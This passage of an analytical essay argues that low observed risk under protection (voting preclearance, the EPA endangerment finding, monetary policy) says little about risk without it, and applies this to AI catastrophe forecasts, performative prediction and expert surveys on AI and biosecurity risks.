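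Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that ending preclearance while it was working was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She noted that the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 discriminatory changes between 1982 and 2006. The low objection rate was also ambiguous, because officials might never have proposed discriminatory rules that they expected the department to block.

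Unlike the three statements about AI, the majority opinion used good results under a protection as evidence that the protection was out of date. Roberts acknowledged that the improvements were in large part due to the Act. His answer to the argument from deterrence was that however clean a state's record became, defenders of preclearance could say that preclearance had kept it clean, and on that reasoning nobody could ever justify ending it. This is a serious objection to the idea of self-undermining use.

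Anyone who claims that a risk is low because of protection therefore needs evidence other than the low risk itself. The 700 blocked changes that Ginsburg cited were such evidence, because they showed what some officials would have done without federal review. The Act also allowed places that had kept a clean record for ten years to be released from review, so it could reduce protection gradually where the need seemed to have passed.

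Within hours of the decision, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that preclearance had blocked. Two months later, North Carolina passed a broad set of voting restrictions, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2016 because legislators had intended to discriminate against Black voters.

The effect on turnout is harder to establish. Desmond Ang (2019) compared turnout changes in places where Congress extended preclearance in 1975 with changes elsewhere, and found that federal oversight raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly because more minority voters turned out. But ending preclearance decades later may not have had the opposite effect.

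Studies have reached conflicting results on whether the 2013 decision widened the racial gap in turnout. Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, used nearly a billion voting records from 2008 to 2022. They found that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew almost twice as fast in places that had lost preclearance as in similar places that never had it. The economist Kyle Raze (2022) also compared the two kinds of places before and after the decision, but found no significant fall in Black turnout relative to white turnout.

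Several things could explain the disagreement. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot after 2012 probably widened the racial turnout gap nationwide, which makes any additional effect harder to isolate. Civil rights groups may also have responded to new restrictions by mobilizing more voters. If so, their extra effort kept turnout up, and a stable figure would understate the effect of losing the protection. Turnout also doesn't measure some kinds of harm. A county can redraw its districts so that Black voters rarely elect the candidate they prefer, even if just as many of them vote.

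If Raze is right, ending preclearance did less damage to turnout than its defenders feared. The majority's inference would still have been weak, because the Court couldn't tell from parity in 2004 what turnout would be without preclearance. Researchers could learn that only by observing elections after preclearance ended.

### The greenhouse gas endangerment finding

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Under the Clean Air Act, this "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles. In August 2025 the EPA proposed withdrawing the finding, and in February 2026 it did so and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks.

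The proposal relied mainly on legal arguments, but included a scientific one in case they failed. The EPA (2025) called the projections behind the 2009 finding "unduly pessimistic". It argued that greenhouse gas concentrations and temperatures had since followed the more optimistic scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It suggested this might be because plants and oceans were absorbing more carbon dioxide than scientists had expected.

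Hausfather explains that climate policy is part of the reason the outlook for emissions has improved. To the extent that policy explains the improvement, citing it as a reason to repeal climate policy is self-undermining. If natural absorption by plants and oceans were the whole explanation, the improvement would persist after the repeal, because that absorption doesn't depend on American vehicle standards.

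The EPA also criticized the 2009 finding for leaving out both emission cuts unrelated to vehicle standards and people's adaptation to climate change. This criticism has some merit, because an estimate of the effect of removing one protection should count the protections that remain, such as the sea walls that coastal towns will keep building whatever the EPA does about cars.

The approach fails if the other protections are also at risk. One agency can drop its rules because it expects the rest of the government to cut emissions, and every other agency can reason the same way. An official who relies on other measures should first check that nobody is repealing them. In this case, environmental groups complained that the administration was undermining other programs that promote cleaner vehicles.

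Much of the scientific argument came from a report by the Climate Working Group, a panel convened by the Department of Energy. Eighty-five climate scientists and other experts wrote a 435-page critique of the report (NationofChange, *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal*, 2026). In January 2026, a federal judge found that the government had set up the panel unlawfully (NRDC, *The EPA Doubles Down on Science Denial to Undo Climate Protections*).

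The EPA dropped the scientific argument from its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency made no new finding about climate science and concluded that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. A court could accept that conclusion however dangerous climate change is, so on this point the rule doesn't depend on a low estimate of climate risk.

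The EPA also argued that its standards were futile. It modeled what would happen if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases from 2027. By 2100, the world would be 0.037°C cooler than in the agency's baseline, which has 1.28°C of further warming, and the sea would be 1.4 centimeters lower. Since real standards would not eliminate all emissions, the EPA also halved the figures, to 0.019°C and 0.7 centimeters. It considers effects of this size trivial. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard analysis, that the rule therefore still depends on the scientific conclusion that the emissions are too small to matter.

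If the standards are futile, that is a good reason to repeal them, however large the danger. But the calculation may itself be circular. The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups object, in a petition published by Earthjustice, to starting the model in 2027. By then, 15 years of standards had already made vehicles cleaner, so the EPA counted only the emissions that remained. According to the groups, the agency was arguing that "the achievements of the standards make those standards futile".

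Robo, Rychowski and colleagues, in *Technical Memorandum on Modeling*, which accompanies the petition, calculated emissions for two other fleets:

| Assumed US vehicles | CO₂ in 2050 (million metric tons) | CO₂ in 2100 (million metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's projection | 1,390 | 1,376 |
| No cleaner than today's | 1,467 | 1,930 |
| No cleaner than those of about 2009 | 2,207 | 2,828 |

Part of the difference in 2100 comes from traffic. The EPA assumes emissions stay constant after 2055, whereas Robo and colleagues assume people will drive more each year.

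The bottom row is the right comparison for judging whether the standards ever achieved anything. It is less useful for predicting the effects of repeal, because emissions already prevented will stay prevented and manufacturers are unlikely to go back to the engines of 2009. The middle row is more useful for that, since manufacturers might stop improving their vehicles without standards. The petition's claim that the EPA understated what its standards had accomplished is well supported, but it doesn't show how much worse things will get without them.

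The EPA's baseline also assumes climate policy. It comes from a scenario called SSP2-4.5, which combines moderate climate policy with middling projections of population and economic growth. In the version used by Robo and colleagues, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by two thirds between 2050 and 2100. The agency's projection of a world without US vehicle standards therefore assumes that others keep cutting emissions. This makes future warming look milder, but it doesn't help the argument that the standards are futile, because the share of emissions from US vehicles rises from about 4 percent in 2027 to almost 10 percent in 2100 as other emissions shrink.

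The EPA defended the word "trivial" partly by noting that scientists can measure the global average temperature only to within about 0.05°C. But a change too small to measure can still do a lot of damage when it affects the whole planet for decades. The EPA also argued that courts consistently treat effects of 1 percent as negligible, but its own halved figure for 2100 is about 1.5 percent of the expected further warming. A government using such a threshold could dismiss many sources of emissions one at a time, although together they cause most of the problem.

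Comparing the repeal's savings with its added harm would be more informative, even though the available figures come from opposing sides and may not cover the same vehicles and years. The EPA expects the repeal to save Americans over $1.3 trillion. According to the petition, critics of the proposal valued the climate benefits of the standards at up to $3.9 trillion.

### The missing record for AI

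In each of these disputes, people were reassured by conditions they could observe but disagreed about the cause. Jet engines are safe, AI companies are evenly matched, Black voter registration has caught up, and emissions are below the worst projections. Observing these conditions doesn't show whether they would last if protections were cut, because that depends on what causes them.

For voting and climate, researchers can at least investigate the cause. Elections take place every two years, and there are detailed records for counties that had preclearance and similar ones that didn't. Scientists measure emissions and temperatures continuously. Studies of *Shelby County* have produced conflicting results, but more elections and better methods could narrow the differences. Congress could also restore preclearance if the evidence of harm became strong enough.

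No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and a few safe years after a cut would add very little to it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a cut has raised the risk over the coming period to 6 percent and that it has made no difference, leaving the risk at 1.5 percent. The period passes without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 94 percent in the first case and 98.5 percent in the second, so the probability that the cut was dangerous falls only from 50 percent to

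0.94 / (0.94 + 0.985) ≈ 49%

The quiet years would change a careful observer's estimate of the probability by about one percentage point, though supporters of the cut would probably cite them as proof that they had been right. A catastrophe would raise the estimate to 80 percent, but by then it might be too late to restore the protection.

The missing record also makes Roberts's objection harder to answer. Defenders of an AI safety program can always say that the program is the reason nothing has happened, but they have no list of blocked catastrophes comparable to the 700 blocked voting changes Ginsburg cited. They can point to smaller things, such as dangerous faults that testers found before a model's release, but how many of those faults would have led to a catastrophe is again a matter of judgment.

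## When a forecast changes the effort it predicted

Governments have no record of past AI catastrophes, so they have to rely partly on forecasts when deciding how much to spend on safety. If they spend more after a high forecast and less after a low one, publishing the forecast changes the risk. To be right, a forecaster then has to predict how people will react to the forecast.

### A model of the loop

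The loop has two steps. A published risk p produces a level of effort m(p), and that effort produces an actual risk r(m). Let effort run from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning everything people could usefully do, and suppose that

r = 10% − 9 percentage points × m

The risk is then 10 percent with no effort and 1 percent with full effort. Suppose also that effort rises in proportion to the forecast and reaches its maximum when the forecast is 10 percent:

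m = 10p, for p up to 10%

A forecaster who expects full effort calculates a risk of 1 percent and publishes that figure. People find it reassuring and make only a tenth of that effort, so the actual risk is 9.1 percent. If the forecaster publishes 10 percent instead, people make the full effort and the risk falls to 1 percent.

| Published risk | Effort | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.1% |
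| 3% | 0.3 | 7.3% |
| 5.3% | 0.53 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 1% |

Only a forecast of about 5.3 percent is still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, and here it is the solution of p = 10% − 0.9p, which is 10% / 1.9.

The 1 percent forecast would also have been correct if people had made the full effort regardless of the forecast. It failed because it assumed the full effort, and people used it to decide how much effort to make.

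### Does a correct public forecast always exist?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a public forecast in ways that made it false. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that this was too pessimistic. At least one public forecast will come true if the quantities involved are bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump (summarized in Palacio-Vera, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, 2023).

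The 1954 proofs used a theorem from topology, but a simpler argument works for a single probability. The actual risk can't be lower than a forecast of 0 percent or higher than a forecast of 100 percent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the actual risk starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If the actual risk changes without jumping, the two must be equal at some point in that range.

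This doesn't tell a forecaster which number to publish. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the forecaster in the model publishes 5.3 percent and people react half as strongly as expected, the actual risk is 7.6 percent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

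If the reaction jumps, every forecast may be wrong. Suppose governments ignore any forecast below 5 percent and make the full effort at 5 percent or above. A forecast below 5 percent leads to a risk of 10 percent, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 1 percent. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which could create a jump like this at the cap. The assessors would face this problem if their estimates accounted for the government's response, but they could avoid it by estimating the risk under the company's existing plans.

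*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can match outcomes on average despite jumps by choosing the forecast partly at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 5 percent with probability 5/9 and a figure just below it with probability 4/9. The actual risk would then average 5/9 × 1% + 4/9 × 10% = 5%, matching the average forecast. But chance would decide whether governments made full effort or none. Perdomo stresses that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still be undesirable.

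### Forecasts that settle and forecasts that swing

Suppose a forecaster checks every year how much effort people are making and publishes a current-effort estimate, the risk at that level of effort. People adjust their effort to the new figure, and the next year's forecast reflects the change. The table shows what happens after a first forecast of 1 percent if people make the full effort when the forecast is 20, 10 or 5 percent.

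| | Weak reaction (full effort at 20%) | Medium reaction (full effort at 10%) | Strong reaction (full effort at 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Year 2 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Year 3 | 5.7% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Year 4 | 7.4% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Year 5 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Year 6 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Fixed point | 6.9% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

With a weak reaction, the forecasts settle within a few years. With a medium reaction, they also settle, but take more than 20 years to come within half a percentage point of the fixed point. With a strong reaction, they swing between 1 and 8.2 percent forever.

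In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers often respond to such changes by retraining their machine-learning model on new data, which the old model has already affected. The paper proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle.

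For a single probability scored by its squared error, "weakly enough" means a one-point change in the forecast changes the actual risk by less than one point. In the table's three columns, the same change in the forecast changes the risk by 0.45, 0.9 and 1.8 points.

The strong reaction has the lowest fixed point, since people who take warnings seriously protect themselves better. But the yearly forecasts never reach it, and the risk averages 4.6 percent instead of the fixed point's 3.6. The forecaster could solve this by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the new estimate each year, which gives successive forecasts of 1, 4.6, 3.2, 3.7 and 3.5 percent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on performative prediction, describes a similar method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

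All these procedures produce wrong forecasts before they reach the fixed point. In every column, the reassuring forecast in year 1 leads people to relax until the risk is above 8 percent. A traffic forecaster can learn from that kind of mistake without much harm, but an AI catastrophe could happen before anyone publishes the correction.

### May a forecaster choose the safer number?

An inaccurate forecast can leave people safer than an accurate one. In the original model, publishing a forecast of 5.3 percent leaves the risk at 5.3 percent, while publishing 10 percent cuts it to 1 percent. A forecaster who knew this might be tempted to publish 10 percent.

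The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, would even reward the exaggeration. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there isn't. Publishing 5.3 percent brings an average penalty of 0.050. Publishing 10 percent brings only 0.018, even though the forecaster expects the risk to be 1 percent once that figure is published. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely and the outcome easier to predict. In a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post about AI systems that make predictions, a reader describes the same two pressures and concludes that they lead to dishonest forecasts.

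Full effort has costs, which the model leaves out. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk in order to produce full effort is secretly deciding how much society should spend, and most forecasters have no authority to do that, even if their aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

The benefit may also be short-lived. When no catastrophe follows, many people will conclude that the warning was a false alarm. If they start halving the forecaster's figures, a published forecast of 10 percent will produce only half the full effort and leave a risk of 5.5 percent. An honest forecast that they believed would have left a slightly lower risk of 5.3 percent.

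The forecaster can also use the 10 percent figure honestly, by presenting it as the risk if nobody makes any effort.

The choice is harder when several forecasts would come true. The model has only one such forecast because a higher forecast always leads to more effort and a lower risk. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Governments might be trackers about AI, restraining their own companies if they expect other countries to do the same and racing if they expect others to race. A low forecast could then come true because it led governments to expect restraint to last, and a high one because it led them to expect restraint to end.

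A forecaster who publishes the low figure in this situation isn't lying, and the high figure would be no more accurate. It seems reasonable to choose the safer forecast, as long as the forecaster also warns that restraint could break down. Otherwise a government might take the low risk for granted and start racing.

Procedures that only look for a forecast that comes true can choose a bad one. In an extreme case, the probability of catastrophe becomes whatever the forecaster publishes. Forecasts of 50 percent and 0 percent would then both be correct, but only the second rules the catastrophe out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable prediction end up at the one with the largest error.

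### When good protection hides the danger

So far we have assumed that the risk without any safety effort, which we will call the hazard, is 10 percent. In practice people don't know the hazard, and they may hope to learn it from forecasts. Suppose it could be 2, 10 or 50 percent, forecasters know which, and full effort removes nine tenths of it. The middle column of the next table gives the forecast that comes true if effort rises with the forecast, as in the original model. The last column instead assumes that companies can measure the hazard themselves and always do whatever it takes to hold the risk at 1 percent.

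| Hazard | Correct forecast if effort rises with the forecast | Correct forecast if companies hold the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1% |

In the middle column, a 25-fold difference in hazard shrinks to a roughly fivefold difference in forecasts. A reader who knows how people react can still work backward from the forecast to the hazard, but small errors can change the result a lot. Raising the forecast from 8 to 9 percent raises the implied hazard from about 29 to about 47 percent.

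In the last column, the forecast is always right but gives no information about the hazard. A legislator who ended the companies' safety work because the forecast was only 1 percent might double the risk or multiply it by 50.

Now suppose a government has to provide the protection and has only the forecast to guide it. It can't hold the risk at 1 percent for every hazard, because the forecast would then always be 1 percent and the government couldn't tell whether to make a small effort or a huge one.

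Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, identified a related problem for central banks. A bank might try to keep inflation on target by adjusting its policy in response to private inflation forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford found that doing this strictly is typically incompatible with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which the forecasts correctly allow for the bank's policy while the bank follows the forecasts, and that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

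When a central bank keeps inflation steady, its contribution is hard to see. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterward to the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good one. As money changed hands faster and faster from 1988 to 1997, the Federal Reserve held growth in the money supply to 3.2 percent a year. When circulation slowed, the Fed let the supply grow by 7.5 percent a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady.

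Friedman gave the Fed credit for this, but his comparison also shows how good control can mislead an observer. A furnace with a good thermostat burns more oil in cold weather, so oil use rises and falls while the indoor temperature barely changes. A homeowner who saw this might wrongly conclude that oil has no effect on the temperature and turn the furnace off to save money. Someone could make the same mistake with the Fed's record, deciding that the money supply doesn't matter because money growth more than doubled without much change in inflation.

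The Fed staff's inflation forecasts may show the effect of such feedback. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) compared forecasts made a year ahead with actual inflation. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, a forecast one point higher tended to go with inflation about one point higher. By the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation, and in the final years of the data, which end in 2016, the two were unrelated. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that policymakers' reactions to the forecasts are one of several possible causes.

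Rowe (2015), in *Did Inflation Targeting Destroy Its Own Signal?*, argues that a central bank that targets inflation makes inflation a noisier sign of trouble. He suggests that it may work better to target total spending in the economy, which he thinks gave a much clearer warning of the last recession. For AI, a clearer sign might be the amount of work needed to keep the risk steady. If developers have to do more and more safety work to hold the risk at 1 percent, the hazard is probably growing, just as a rising heating oil bill is a sign of colder weather. This sign is imperfect because safety work can also become more expensive for other reasons.

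### Prices that anticipate a rescue

Share prices can hide a danger in the same way. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) consider a board that uses the company's share price to judge whether to replace its chief executive. If investors expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, the price will already include the benefit. A moderate price may therefore mean that the chief executive is bad and about to be replaced, or not bad enough to replace. Goldstein gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of regulators who wait for a bank's share price to fall far before they step in. If investors expect them to step in, the price might rise, and the regulators lose the signal they were waiting for.

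In the model, investors know the company's true condition, while the board has only the share price and some rough information of its own about that condition. If the board's own information is fairly precise, the board can tell which of the two explanations for a moderate price is right, and it acts when it should. If the information is less precise, the board may misread the price and act too often or too rarely. If it is poor, the board can't learn what it needs from the price at all. The board therefore still needs good information of its own to make use of what investors know.

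A government reading a 1 percent forecast of AI catastrophe is in a similar position to the board. Even a rough safety test of its own might distinguish a 2 percent hazard from a 50 percent hazard that companies are holding down. If the government closed its testing office because the forecast was low, it would lose the information it needs to understand the forecast.

Bond and colleagues also propose a market on whether the board will act. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did something similar for AI by forecasting both catastrophes and restrictions on the release of new systems. If forecasters give a low risk of catastrophe and a high chance of government action, they may see a serious danger and expect governments to control it. If they give a low risk but expect little action, they probably think the hazard is small or that someone else will deal with it.

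Investors who expect a rescue may also have less reason to reveal what they know. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) show that private information about a problem is worth less to investors if an authority is likely to fix it. Those who know that a company is in trouble make smaller trades, and the market becomes less informative. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, find that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices. AI forecasters might similarly put less work into studying a danger they are sure governments will remove.

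### Governments that wait for a warning

Some forecasters in both the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel expected governments to act once the danger from AI became clear. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what governments treat as a warning.

If governments wait for forecasts to rise before acting, forecasters can end up keeping their estimates low because they expect governments to act, while governments don't act because the estimates are low. This is the first row of the original model, where a forecast of 1 percent leads to a risk of 9.1 percent.

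If governments are waiting for an accident before they act, a low forecast can be correct, because an accident can alarm people whatever forecasters have said. The forecast could still weaken the response, because governments need trained staff and legal powers to react quickly, and they may not prepare if the estimate is low. This also depends on the accident coming before the catastrophe, and the 2026 panel's median expert put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 at only 62 percent.

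### Do AI forecasts influence policy enough to matter?

A skeptic could object that forecasts barely change AI safety effort, because governments pay little attention to probabilities of catastrophe. If people in the original model reacted a tenth as strongly, publishing 1 percent would lead to a risk of 9.9 percent, and publishing 10 percent to a risk of 9.1 percent. Forecasters could then mostly ignore the effect of their forecasts.

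The objection is plausible for now. LeCun and Sacks based their reassurances on arguments about technology and markets, not on published probabilities, and a single estimate is unlikely to change a national budget. But forecasts affect effort much more when governments build them into rules, as the EPA did when it based its endangerment finding partly on climate projections. A cap on AI companies' estimated risk would link forecasts to safety effort even more directly.

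The objection is also a problem for some low estimates. A forecaster who thinks governments ignore forecasts can't count on a high forecast to make them act. The forecaster needs another reason to expect a response, such as pressure from voters after an accident or companies' fear of lawsuits.

Good protection would hide the danger even if forecasts had no influence on safety effort. In the example where companies hold the risk at 1 percent, they measure the hazard themselves and never look at the forecast. The forecast is the same for a small hazard and a large one only because the forecaster expects the companies to succeed.

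## Asking experts for the risk at different levels of protection

Readers can't tell from a forecast of 1 percent whether companies are holding down a small hazard or a large one. They could tell if the forecaster estimated the risk at several levels of protection. Researchers in two large studies have asked experts for estimates of this kind, but only for more protection than exists now, not for less.

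### AI models and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes its July 2025 study of whether large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might help people cause an epidemic. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and protection.

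Thirteen scenarios described what AI models might be able to do. In one, a model tested in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In others, AI enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

The participants also estimated the risk in the influenza scenarios with two kinds of protection in place. One was a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download and alter them, along with safeguards against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was laws in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

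| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

These figures are much more useful for a decision than the 0.3 percent alone. If each life is valued at $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. If AI gave half of non-experts this ability, lowering the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would be worth about $8.5 billion a year. A reader who saw only the 0.3 percent figure might conclude that no protection could be worth more than $3 billion.

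The 0.4 percent estimate would be easy to misuse because it assumes that the law requires DNA companies to screen orders. According to TIME, the law did not require this when the experts answered, between December 2024 and February 2025. A legislator could wrongly cite the estimate as a reason to oppose a bill that would require screening.

The 1.25 percent estimate assumes a certain level of AI ability but doesn't specify any safeguards, so participants had to use their own expectations of those. It therefore isn't an estimate of the risk without protection. The assumption about AI's abilities may also have influenced what participants expected, since safeguards probably work badly in a world where AI has already helped half of non-experts make a virus.

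Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the risk without and then with the two measures. One says 0.2 percent both times, another goes from 1.25 to 1.2 percent, and the last goes from 3 to 0.4 percent. The medians are 1.25 and 0.4 percent, as in the study, which is a difference of 0.85 percentage points, but the median reduction among the experts is only 0.05 points. Researchers can avoid this by calculating each expert's change before summarizing the group.

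### When the condition comes true

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. But by April 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, had found in a study with the institute that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, answering long questions about biological threats. The 0.3 percent estimate was out of date before the institute published it, because it mostly reflected futures in which AI could not yet match the top virologists.

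A later survey suggests that forecasters may react less to an event than they predicted when it was hypothetical. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the views of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whom the institute surveyed after the o3 result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, rather than the 1.5 percent that the experts' earlier conditional estimate implied. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys had different samples and the later one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but it is a reason to be careful with conditional estimates.

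One possible reason is that a model with a high test score may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had all the materials but minimal instructions. Among those with only the internet, 6.6 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of those who also had AI models from the summer of 2025. That difference could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 12 percent with only the internet and 27 percent with AI as well.

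Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The trial also bears on withdrawing protection, because some of the models ran without their biosecurity safeguards. Novices with access to the models did no better than novices without AI. This is some evidence that removing those safeguards in mid-2025 would not have given many beginners the skills to make a virus. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, whom the trial didn't include, and about the much more capable models that companies have released since. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, with 25 percent succeeding with AI and 5 percent without it, they would change their median estimate to 0.7 percent.

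Researchers can therefore measure part of the effect of withdrawing a safeguard, at least when they can switch it off in a laboratory. Experts then have to estimate only the other factors, such as how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how well health services would contain it.

### Twenty-four risks in two scenarios

The study by Saeri and colleagues covers many more dangers and describes protection in much less detail. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

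For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", existing practices continue and nobody adds measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", organizations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, only five of them remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. The table shows the change for the three of these five with the highest business-as-usual figures, and for two other risks that fell substantially.

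| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or governments release unsafe AI systems because they are racing one another. The experts thought mitigation would remove more than half of this risk, but less than two fifths of the risk that AI concentrates power in a few hands. One expert explained that the organizations developing AI are often also best placed to benefit from it, and that technical measures can't easily reverse this.

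The drop from 18 risks to five makes the changes in the estimates sound larger than they are, because a risk that falls only from 10.5 to 9.5 percent leaves the list. Misalignment left it at 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, and they warn that slightly different definitions of harm could have moved some risks across it. Readers also cannot add up the figures to get an overall risk, because the same disaster could count under several of the risks.

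The largest reductions were mostly in risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations that their study can't separate. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a high number may have more room to fall. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their results don't show what a government should fund. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than people with a forecasting record.

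The experts understood "pragmatic" differently, as their written comments show. One, writing about misalignment, attributed much of the reduction to slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. Another, writing about dangerous capabilities, imagined controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. An expert writing about discrimination had in mind bias audits and more diverse training data. Many governments would not consider slowing AI progress pragmatic, so part of the estimated benefit may come from policies they would never adopt.

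"Existing practices" is also ambiguous. If a company tests every new model for a month, it could continue that practice by testing each future model for a month, or by keeping the same number of testers while it releases more models. In the second case, each model would get less protection, even though the company had cut nothing.

### Why the results can't be reversed

Someone might try to estimate the effect of a cut by reversing these comparisons. Pragmatic mitigations lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points, so perhaps withdrawing today's protection would raise it by a similar amount.

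The increase in risk from withdrawing today's protection could be much larger. Pragmatic mitigations leave 56 percent of the business-as-usual risk of 21.5 percent. If today's protection has the same proportional effect, the risk without it would be about 38.5 percent, which is 17 points higher. If protection has diminishing returns, the increase would be larger still.

Withdrawing protection could also change the risk by less than adding to it would. A company that stopped doing safety research would keep its earlier findings, and engineers who had learned to test for a dangerous fault might keep doing so out of habit. Some protection may also achieve little until people add to it, as when a testing office finds faults but has no power to delay a release. Researchers need to ask about withdrawal separately to learn which of these effects the experts expect to dominate.

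Large studies that ask such a question about AI are hard to find. Individual forecasters, including Christiano and Shah, have estimated the risk if less effort went into safety, but only informally and without naming specific measures. The closest studies of larger groups changed the question in a different way.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The first question came from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The Harvard version added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without restrictions. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers.

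That gap can't be treated as the value of restrictions, because the wording wasn't the only thing that differed. The people at the event had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The survey's report lists all of these, along with the added word "unimpeded", as likely reasons for the difference. To isolate the word's effect, the organizers could have included it in the question for only half the audience.

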